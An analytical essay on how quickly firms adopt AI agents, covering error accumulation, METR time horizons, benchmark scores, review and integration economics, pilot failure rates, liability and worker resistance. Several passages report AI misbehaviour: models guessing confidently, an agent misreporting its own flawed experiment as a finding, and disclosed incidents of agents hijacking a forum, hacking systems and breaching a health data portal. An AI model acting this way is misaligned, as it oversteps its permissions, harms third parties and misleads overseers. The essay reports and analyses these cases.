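AI is spreading among firms roughly three times as fast as cloud computing did. Its logistic growth rate, k, is about 0.5 a year in the Census Bureau's older series (3.7 percent of firms in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025), in its newer one (17.3 to 24.6 percent in under 11 months) and in Eurostat's. The rate was about 0.15 for cloud computing from 2014 to 2025 and just under 0.1 for ERP software in Sweden from 2009 to 2023. At these rates, going from 10 to 90 percent of firms would take about nine years for AI and thirty for cloud computing, and half of American firms would be using AI by early 2029.

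The formula assumes that every firm will eventually adopt, so it understates how fast ERP spread, since many firms will never need it. There is also no sign yet of a sudden acceleration in AI use. Bonney and colleagues report that firms' answers around the end of 2025 implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months. The actual share in late July was 21.8 percent.

These rates include any firm that uses AI at all, even if one employee only asked a chatbot a question in the past two weeks. Similarly, a firm that rents only its email counts as a cloud user. The cloud use that required firms to reorganize their work reached only a third as many firms as email did. Agents that can operate ordinary software have existed only since about late 2024, and the Census figure does not separate them from chatbots, so it can't yet show whether digital labor will spread as fast as AI use in general.

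## Reliability and the step from single tasks to whole jobs

An employee who asks a chatbot a question can ignore a bad answer. But a firm that gives an agent a whole job relies on it to complete many different tasks, some with hundreds of steps, while nobody reads every result. The agent's failure rate therefore matters more, and so does the firm's ability to detect failures.

### How errors accumulate

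Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of 100-step tasks, it can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

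People don't meet that standard either. Raymond Panko concluded in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998) that even carefully built spreadsheets have errors in at least 1 percent of their formula cells. By the same calculation, at most 37 percent of sheets with 100 formulas would be free of errors. Offices rely on spreadsheets anyway, presumably because many errors do little harm and colleagues catch some of the others.

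Agents also catch some of their own errors, so the formula is too pessimistic. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps but fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared failed attempts by older and newer models and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. A crash shows an agent that its program has a fault, but an accounting system may accept an invoice booked to the wrong supplier without any warning.

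Uncorrected mistakes can also cause further ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues found that language models were more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from included their own earlier errors, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

The formula doesn't apply to separate tasks. An agent that enters 200 invoices with 99 percent accuracy gets about two wrong, and the other 198 are still usable. Jobs made up of many short, separate items are therefore much less vulnerable to accumulating errors than jobs where someone spends weeks building one thing.

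### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count, because an agent may write in one go what a person writes in twenty edits. METR instead measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt most of its software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the logarithm of human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks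 they complete.

METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours with 50 percent success, and tasks that take about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The uncertainty ranges were 5 to 61 hours for the first estimate and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the second. METR thought companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent.

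METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's earlier data, the tasks models could finish 80 percent of the time were four to ten times shorter than those they could finish half the time. If that ratio still holds, and the reported work week means 40-hour tasks finished half the time, these models would finish tasks of 4 to 10 hours 80 percent of the time.

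These numbers are less exact than they look. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the earlier suite had few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them. METR's reviewers also rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Human time is also not a uniform measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

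METR's testers also came to each task without any background, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee, who might do the same task much faster.

### A constant chance of failure

Half the time is not good enough for most jobs, so an employer needs to know how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99 percent of the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate this. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

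success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If an agent's horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, the longest task it can complete with probability p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). For an agent with a 24-hour horizon and a target of 99 percent, that is 24 × 0.0145 hours, or about 21 minutes.

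| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 21 minutes | about 1 minute |

When Ord proposed his model, it fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. It predicts that an AI system's 80 percent horizon will be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, METR had measured about a quarter, with an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The fit looks worse for the systems of May 2026. Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 3.9 hours for a system with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, but METR estimated 1.5 hours. The 12-hour estimate is so uncertain, however, that this gap is only weak evidence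 against the model.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used success = 0.5^((t/h)^k). When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The last column of the table uses 0.6, which gives much lower success rates on short tasks than a constant failure rate does. But METR's curve fits slightly better than Ord's new formula and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain," so the 21-minute figure is only illustrative.

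For people, k was about 0.37, so their success rate fell more slowly on long tasks. METR's human testers completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant rate would predict 6 percent. The testers were new to the tasks and had been told to work fast, so professionals in their own jobs would surely do better. Even so, the best agents' 50 percent horizon is now much longer than the testers'.

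### Failures that a firm can predict

The apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each half. It would complete 48 percent of ten-hour tasks and 44 percent of twenty-hour ones, because nearly all its successes would come from the easier half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that really falls during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two under certain assumptions, and Zhao found no convincing sign in such runs that the failure rate falls.

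If failures are concentrated in particular tasks, a firm can learn which ones to avoid. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After a trial, a firm could hand over the tasks the agent always completes and keep the ones it always fails. Only the mixed group would need constant checking. Zhao also cites an analysis in which requiring success on all four runs of a task shortened the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If agents failed at random, at the same constant rate on every task, the factor would be four.

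A trial is less useful if small changes in a task lead to different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks. They measured whether agents behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with small changes, failed predictably and avoided severe errors. Reliability had improved only slightly, while success rates had risen a lot. The study predates the best current models, but it gives reason to doubt that higher scores will automatically bring reliability.

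Firms would also benefit from agents that admit when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

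These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, a guessing rate of 59 percent means about 24 wrong answers and 16 refusals, while a rate of 4 percent means one or two wrong answers. At the lower rate, a supervisor could spend nearly all the available time on questions the model had declined to answer. The differences between companies suggest that developers can reduce guessing considerably if they choose to, though the test covers factual recall and not long office tasks.

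### Tests on real work

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks. Several other tests come closer to paid work. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks that resemble their own work. Brand and Burnham describe such tasks, including compiling a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files.

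| Test | What the score counts | High score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Results that experts rate at least as good as a professional's | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Share of the standards for employees' work that the results meet | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects done at least as well as by the paid professional | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
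| AA-Briefcase | Tasks on which the result meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) |

The scores come from different models and can't be ranked directly, but they also depend on how strictly each test defines success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria on AA-Briefcase than any other model, yet met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. Computer-use benchmarks show the same gap between partial credit and full completion.

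We also shouldn't expect a person to score 100 percent on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. Two equally good professionals doing the same project would each match or beat the other about half the time, or a bit more often if some results tied. By that standard, GPT-5.4 outperformed the typical expert on GDPval's tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 was not far from matching freelancers on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are tidier because experts devised them for the test, while the Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for.

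Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index. In the same round, the Center for AI Safety measured 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The set-up helps the agents. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that each agent in this round had up to 24 hours of computing time per project and more than 30 professional programs, and that a second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would. An employer could copy most of this set-up, at some cost.

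Epoch AI's test is the closest to a manager's own decision, because Hong and colleagues judged the models' work as they would an employee's. A score of 65 percent was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

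Claude Fable 5.1 was reliable enough at one task, making basic charts. It usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Epoch began using digital labor for this one small task rather than to fill a vacant job.

The remaining failures are increasingly failures of judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Every agent, including Claude Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier of a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations (The College Fix's *Far from human level*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest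 model "almost" as good as most experts at most computer tasks and thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors. That is progress, but it may make checking harder, because it takes a researcher to see that an experiment had the wrong settings, while anyone can spot a missing page.

### Weakest links

An agent that does most of a job well may still add little if it does one part badly. The economist Michael Kremer described this effect in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified version of his model, the value of a product is

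Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the product's value if everyone does every task perfectly, and each q is the share of that value that survives one task. If an agent performs nine tasks at 0.99 and a tenth at 0.5, the product keeps 46 percent of its value. Making the first nine perfect raises this only to 50 percent, while improving the tenth to 0.99 instead raises it to 90 percent.

The hours that must stay human set a similar limit. If they are a share s of the job's hours, output per worker can rise to at most 1/s times its old level, however fast and cheap the agents are. If a tenth of the hours stay human, the maximum is ten times the old level. Time spent reviewing the agents' work lowers the maximum further. If checking takes a fifth as long as the work it replaces, ten hours of the old job still need one hour of human work and 1.8 hours of review, so output per worker rises to only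 about 3.6 times its old level.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as in Barnett's pessimistic case, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve.

When an agent takes over part of a job, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Suppose a consultant spends one hour with a client and nine hours writing a report, and charges $1,000, or $100 an hour. If an agent writes the report, the consultant earns $1,000 for each hour with a client, minus the cost of the agent. The consultant may not keep all of that, because competitors can cut their fees and there may not be ten times as many clients to fill the same hours.

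Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb develop this idea in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, workers use the time they save when some of their tasks are automated to do the remaining tasks better, so partial automation can raise their income. Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. Firms may therefore do best to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if the technology improves smoothly. This gives some theoretical support to Aschenbrenner's expectation of a sudden jump. Automating half of a job's hours can at most double output per worker, while automating nine tenths can raise it up to tenfold, and automating the last tenth removes the limit.

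### When review pays

An agent doesn't have to be reliable enough to work alone before a firm has reason to use it. For a task that takes a person one hour at wage w, Esposito and Zhang's condition for automating it is

a + w × v ≤ w

where a is the cost of the AI, including failed attempts, and v is the hours of review and correction needed for one acceptable result.

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour at $40 an hour, and an AI agent can do it for $3. If the worker needs 20 minutes to review the result, the total is $16.33 and the firm saves $23.67. If review takes an hour, the total is $43, which is more than the task costs without the agent. The agent saves money only if review takes less than 55.5 minutes. Making the AI free would save $3, the same as cutting review by four and a half minutes, so cheaper tokens do little for tasks like this.

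The most capable models are an exception. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites figures showing that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main index. With 20 minutes of review, an agent at that price would save 13 cents on a $40 task. It makes more sense for work that would take a person a day.

An agent can also fail often and still be worth using. Suppose the reviewer needs 20 minutes to decide whether a result is acceptable, and a person redoes the whole task if it isn't. If the AI costs $3, the agent saves money when it succeeds more than about 41 percent of the time. If the decision takes 50 minutes, the agent has to succeed about 91 percent of the time. Unreliable agents are therefore much more useful when programs can test their output automatically, and less useful when their failures are failures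 of judgment.

This assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. If one result in 40 contains a $1,000 mistake that the reviewer misses, the expected loss is $25 per task, more than the firm saves. People make expensive mistakes too, so the firm should count only the additional ones, but few firms know how often their staff make such mistakes.

Esposito and Zhang's basic condition leaves out the fixed cost of integration, which the savings must also cover. If a firm saves $23.67 per task and spends $20,000 on connecting and instructing the agent, it recovers the money after about 845 tasks.

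## Integration costs and trust in agent deployments so far

A firm can recover its integration costs only if it has enough similar tasks to hand over, and many small firms don't. Research on an earlier kind of AI suggests that this problem rules out a lot of automation that is technically possible.

### The cost of the last mile

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks that people do partly by eye, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of an equally accurate system. According to Brookings' summary of the research, *The last mile problem in AI*, AI could technically do 80 percent of the vision tasks, but only 23 percent of them, measured by pay, were worth automating after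 the cost of customizing a system for each firm.

One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients. A system that took over the checking would save $14,400 a year. If it lasted five years, and the bakery discounted future savings at 5 percent a year as the study does, the savings would be worth

$14,400 × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴) ≈ $65,000

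The bakery would have to pay for engineers, example images, training, maintenance and regular retraining out of that sum, and Svanberg and colleagues conclude that it would not be worth it. According to Brookings, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if a supplier sold one system to a whole industry at a competitive price, automation could be profitable for up to 88 percent of vision work, again measured by pay.

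General-purpose agents bring office work closer to the 88 percent case, because the developer trains one model and spreads the cost over all its customers. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the vision study to let firms automate part of a task. They found that a firm building its own systems would automate about 11 percent of vision work by pay, and most of the savings would come from partial automation. The share rises sharply when all firms can use the same service or agent. (The 11 percent doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since the first study, because the two models calculate costs and savings differently.)

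Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. That applies less to a firm that rents an agent, because the developer pays to improve the model. The firm still has to pay for work specific to its business, such as connecting its records and testing the agent on its own cases.

Suppose the bakery also receives 200 supplier invoices a month, and an employee paid $25 an hour spends five minutes entering each one. An agent that costs $1 per invoice, plus a minute of the employee's time to review each entry, would save about $133 a month. A $20,000 integration project would take 12.5 years to pay for itself. If the owner could set up the agent in two days, at a cost of $400 in time, the savings would cover that cost in three months.

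Organizational barriers are small in a firm like this, because the owner holds all the passwords, knows which suppliers have merged, and needs nobody's approval. The agent only has to work well enough and be easy enough to set up. Epoch AI, a small research organization in a similar position, partly automated its chart-making soon after a model could do the work reliably.

### Why AT&T employed operators until 1978

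In larger firms, a task that looks simple may be hard to automate because other work depends on it. Telephone operators used to connect each call by hand. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't finish replacing manual switching until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so the usual explanations don't fit. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce.

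Manual switching had shaped AT&T's prices, accounting, billing, equipment and dealings with customers. The company had to adapt these and the machines to each other before automation could work well. Even then, automation paid off only in large markets, because its main benefit was to keep costs from rising with the number of possible connections. That number is n(n − 1)/2 for n telephones, or about 500,000 for 1,000 telephones and 5 billion for 100,000.

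AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay, because the company could justify higher rates by investing in equipment.

Switchboard automation is a better precedent for software that changes a process than for a drop-in remote worker. Callers had to learn to dial, whereas a clerk's colleagues can work much as before if an agent reads the same emails, fills in the same forms and does everything else they relied on the clerk for. Feigenbaum and Gross make a similar point about robot waiters. A robot that only carries food leaves someone else to take orders, clear the tables and bring the bill.

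### From choosing a process to handing it over

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how organizations use agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. About half of these systems served the technology industry, but finance and corporate services were almost as common. The researchers found many participants at events for agent builders and through their own contacts, and they left out agents that never reached users, so the results describe relatively successful projects.

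A project usually starts with choosing a process. According to OpenAI (2026), its new deployment business typically begins with a short diagnosis of where AI would help most, then works on a few processes chosen with the customer's managers. Organizations tend to look for savings that are easy to measure. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents wanted higher productivity, but only 12 percent wanted to reduce risk.

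The agent then needs data. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2025), half of marketing technology leaders said their organizations lacked the technical systems and data that agents require. In five of the 20 projects that Pan and colleagues studied closely, old software and existing security rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. Permissions add work because 69 percent of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. One team whose agent handles medical records has a contract that bars the model's developer from training on them.

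Two teams in regulated fields found no suitable public data for testing and spent months collecting and labeling their own. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases and relied on users' feedback or comparing versions in live use.

Monitoring continues after launch. Some teams have a second model rate its confidence in each answer, send the doubtful ones to an expert and check a random sample of the rest. A new model can also break an agent that worked with the old one, so better models don't automatically improve every deployed agent. One team kept old models running for this reason.

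At handover, the agent usually takes on only part of the job. In many of the projects, experts still approve its actions, even when the agent has done most of the preparation.

Firms rarely publish the cost of each stage. The consultancy ISG reported in *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) that organizations had spent an average of $1.3 million on AI, but that figure covers all their AI projects to date. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running the models was negligible compared with the pay of the experts who would otherwise do the work.

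### How much agents do alone

Of the systems in the survey, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For instance, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

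Short runs make sense because errors accumulate. At 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time. The teams were also using models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents that can now finish a day's programming could probably run for longer, but teams that can't test the results have little reason to allow it.

The study's most quoted figure, that 74 percent of systems rely on human evaluation, is less reliable. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so the figure represents about 23 systems. Respondents could choose several methods, and their answers cover checks during development as well as in daily use, so the figure doesn't mean that people check three quarters of everything agents produce.

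Even closely supervised agents can be useful. Only 39 percent of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with other software or with people, but 83 percent of those that had preferred the agent. Interviewed teams said that agents which took minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. However, both findings rely on builders judging their own products.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a stronger test for *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12 percent and the number of people who started work by 18 percent, and 17 percent more were still in the job after 30 days. The agent did one well-defined part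 of the recruiters' work at large scale, while people still made the hiring decisions. These conditions favor an agent, but they are fairly common in business.

Companies report bigger gains, often without a comparison group. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) cites the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose documentation tool reportedly cut the resources needed by 80 percent and the time from weeks to minutes. Such savings are plausible for standard documents, but the figures don't show how much time staff spend reviewing the drafts.

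### Engineers at the customer's office

Suppliers of agents are hiring many more people to install them, which suggests that agents are not yet drop-in workers. These people, called forward-deployed engineers, work inside a customer's organization and build the supplier's product into the customer's systems. The role began at the software company Palantir. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, reports that advertisements for such jobs on the site Indeed rose more than 800 percent in nine months of 2025.

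In May 2026, OpenAI launched a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion and agreed to buy a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other specialists. Anthropic announced a similar venture that month with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has about $1.5 billion in committed capital. *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business is spending $1 billion on its own unit. With these ventures and Microsoft's 6,000 specialists, the companies are betting heavily that customers need help.

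Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that using its model in a firm's core operations "takes hands-on engineering" and close knowledge of the business. The new company is for mid-sized firms, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do this themselves. In the paper's example, engineers work with a medical group's clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit the way they already work.

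The number of engineers could limit how fast agents spread. If a team of five needs six months for each project, the 150 people joining OpenAI's venture could complete 60 projects a year. The venture's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so one project for each would take 33 years. Microsoft's group of 6,000 could complete 2,400 projects a year at the same rate. Teams would presumably get faster as they reused earlier work, and agents could write much of the code.

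This is strong evidence that current agents are not drop-in workers for a firm's core operations. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects integration to be laborious until a full substitute arrives. Suppliers also have other reasons to send engineers, since they learn what customers need and a customer whose systems they have built is less likely to leave. A better test would be whether a typical project takes less engineering time as models improve. If that time stays the same through several generations of models, the expectation that a more capable agent will need little integration becomes much harder to defend.

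### Do 95 percent of pilots fail?

The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the group reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, conducted 52 interviews with representatives of organizations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences.

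The report doesn't explain the basis for its 95 percent figure. Its closest figures are for AI tools made for a specific task: 60 percent of organizations had evaluated such tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production. If these are all shares of the same group, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot put a tool into production, so the failure rate was 75 percent. It would be 95 percent only if the 5 percent were a share of the pilots. If the 5 percent came from the 52 interviews, it would represent only two or three organizations.

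The definition of success was also demanding. Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who points out that a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved a little money would count as a failure. About 40 percent of organizations had successfully introduced general-purpose language models, which are closer to the agents that firms can rent today. Raynovich also sees a conflict of interest, because the report promotes the kind of technology that NANDA develops. His own evidence, more than 130 published case studies, is no more representative, and he admits that it favors successes.

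Other surveys suggest that many pilots fail, but far fewer than 95 percent. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organization scrapped 46 percent of its trial projects before production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects had risen from 17 to 42 percent. ISG found that 31 percent of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share in 2024. Both can be true because firms that try more projects can abandon more and also complete more. Both surveys cover AI in general, so neither gives a success rate for agents.

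In June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that organizations would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Its announcement didn't explain how it reached that figure. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organizations had invested in agents. The forecast also reflects the market of early 2025, when Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agents" offered real ones.

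Agents could still spread quickly even if Gartner's forecast of cancellations proves right. Nearly 60 percent of the projects would survive, and Gartner predicted in the same announcement that agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. A high cancellation rate is also partly to be expected when firms can rent software by the month. Firms can also reverse course after a launch, as Klarna did when it brought people back into customer service after relying heavily on AI.

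### Incidents, liability and permissions

An agent that fails to finish its work wastes money, but one that acts outside its instructions can harm people who never agreed to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing such incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Earlier that month, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes an agent's hack of a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the best known of the recent cases.

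Four more disclosures followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. By then it had published 19 cases. Information Age reported in November that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

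The failure rate behind these nineteen cases is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The delays in detection are more worrying for a firm that wants to rely on agents. A manager can tolerate occasional errors if someone finds them quickly, but a breach that goes unnoticed for months may affect thousands of records.

The disclosures have had no visible effect on overall AI use so far. The share of American firms using AI rose slightly during October, but that figure includes chatbots, which a firm could keep using while postponing a project that gives an agent access to customer records.

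The firm that deploys an agent will often be liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Contracts for business software commonly limit the supplier's liability, often to about a year's fees. Under such a contract, if an agent that costs $12,000 a year makes a $1 million mistake, the customer could bear $988,000 of the loss.

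Insurance may not cover harm caused by agents. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Some insurers sell separate policies for AI errors, but they have few past claims on which to base prices.

Firms were already limiting what agents could do before the 2026 incidents. Pan and colleagues describe several of these limits, which also reduce the damage an agent can do if someone plants hidden instructions in a document it reads.

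| Limit | How it works | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent investigates a fault and writes a report | Make the change |
| Sandbox | The agent's changes have to pass automatic checks before they reach the live system | Write and update the checks |
| Restricted interface | The agent can use only a short list of approved functions | Build the interface and handle everything outside it |
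| Matching permissions | The agent can open only what its user can open | Correct access that is already too broad |
| Required approval | The agent stops before critical steps | Review each of those steps |

Each limit makes an agent safer but leaves people with some of the work, so firms will want to relax the limits as they gain confidence. How long that takes depends on how quickly they can observe cases. If an agent has an independent probability r of making a serious mistake in each case, its chance of completing n cases without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. A firm needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake to be 95 percent confident that r is below 1 in 1,000.

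A firm that processes 20,000 invoices a month could collect that evidence in less than a week, but one that processes 200 would need 15 months. By then, the supplier would probably have replaced the model, and the firm would have to repeat at least some of the test. Small firms could instead rely on a supplier's results from many customers, if the supplier publishes its failures promptly and those customers do similar work.

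## Resistance from workers and customers

A firm that trusts an agent and has paid to connect it can still face opposition. Employees may strike, sue or withhold what they know, and customers may insist on dealing with a person. How much this slows the spread of digital labor depends on whether the firm can get the work done without the people who object.

### Who can refuse

| Means | Who has the power | Where it is strongest |
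|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Unions that an employer has to bargain with | Film and television, ports |
| Strike | Workers the employer can't quickly replace | Ports, railways, film production |
| Works council | Elected staff representatives with a legal right to consultation | Large employers in Germany, France and other European countries |
| Dismissal law | Individual employees, through courts and tribunals | Permanent jobs in China and much of Europe |
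| Quiet refusal | Anyone whose knowledge the agent needs | Experienced staff whose work has few written procedures |

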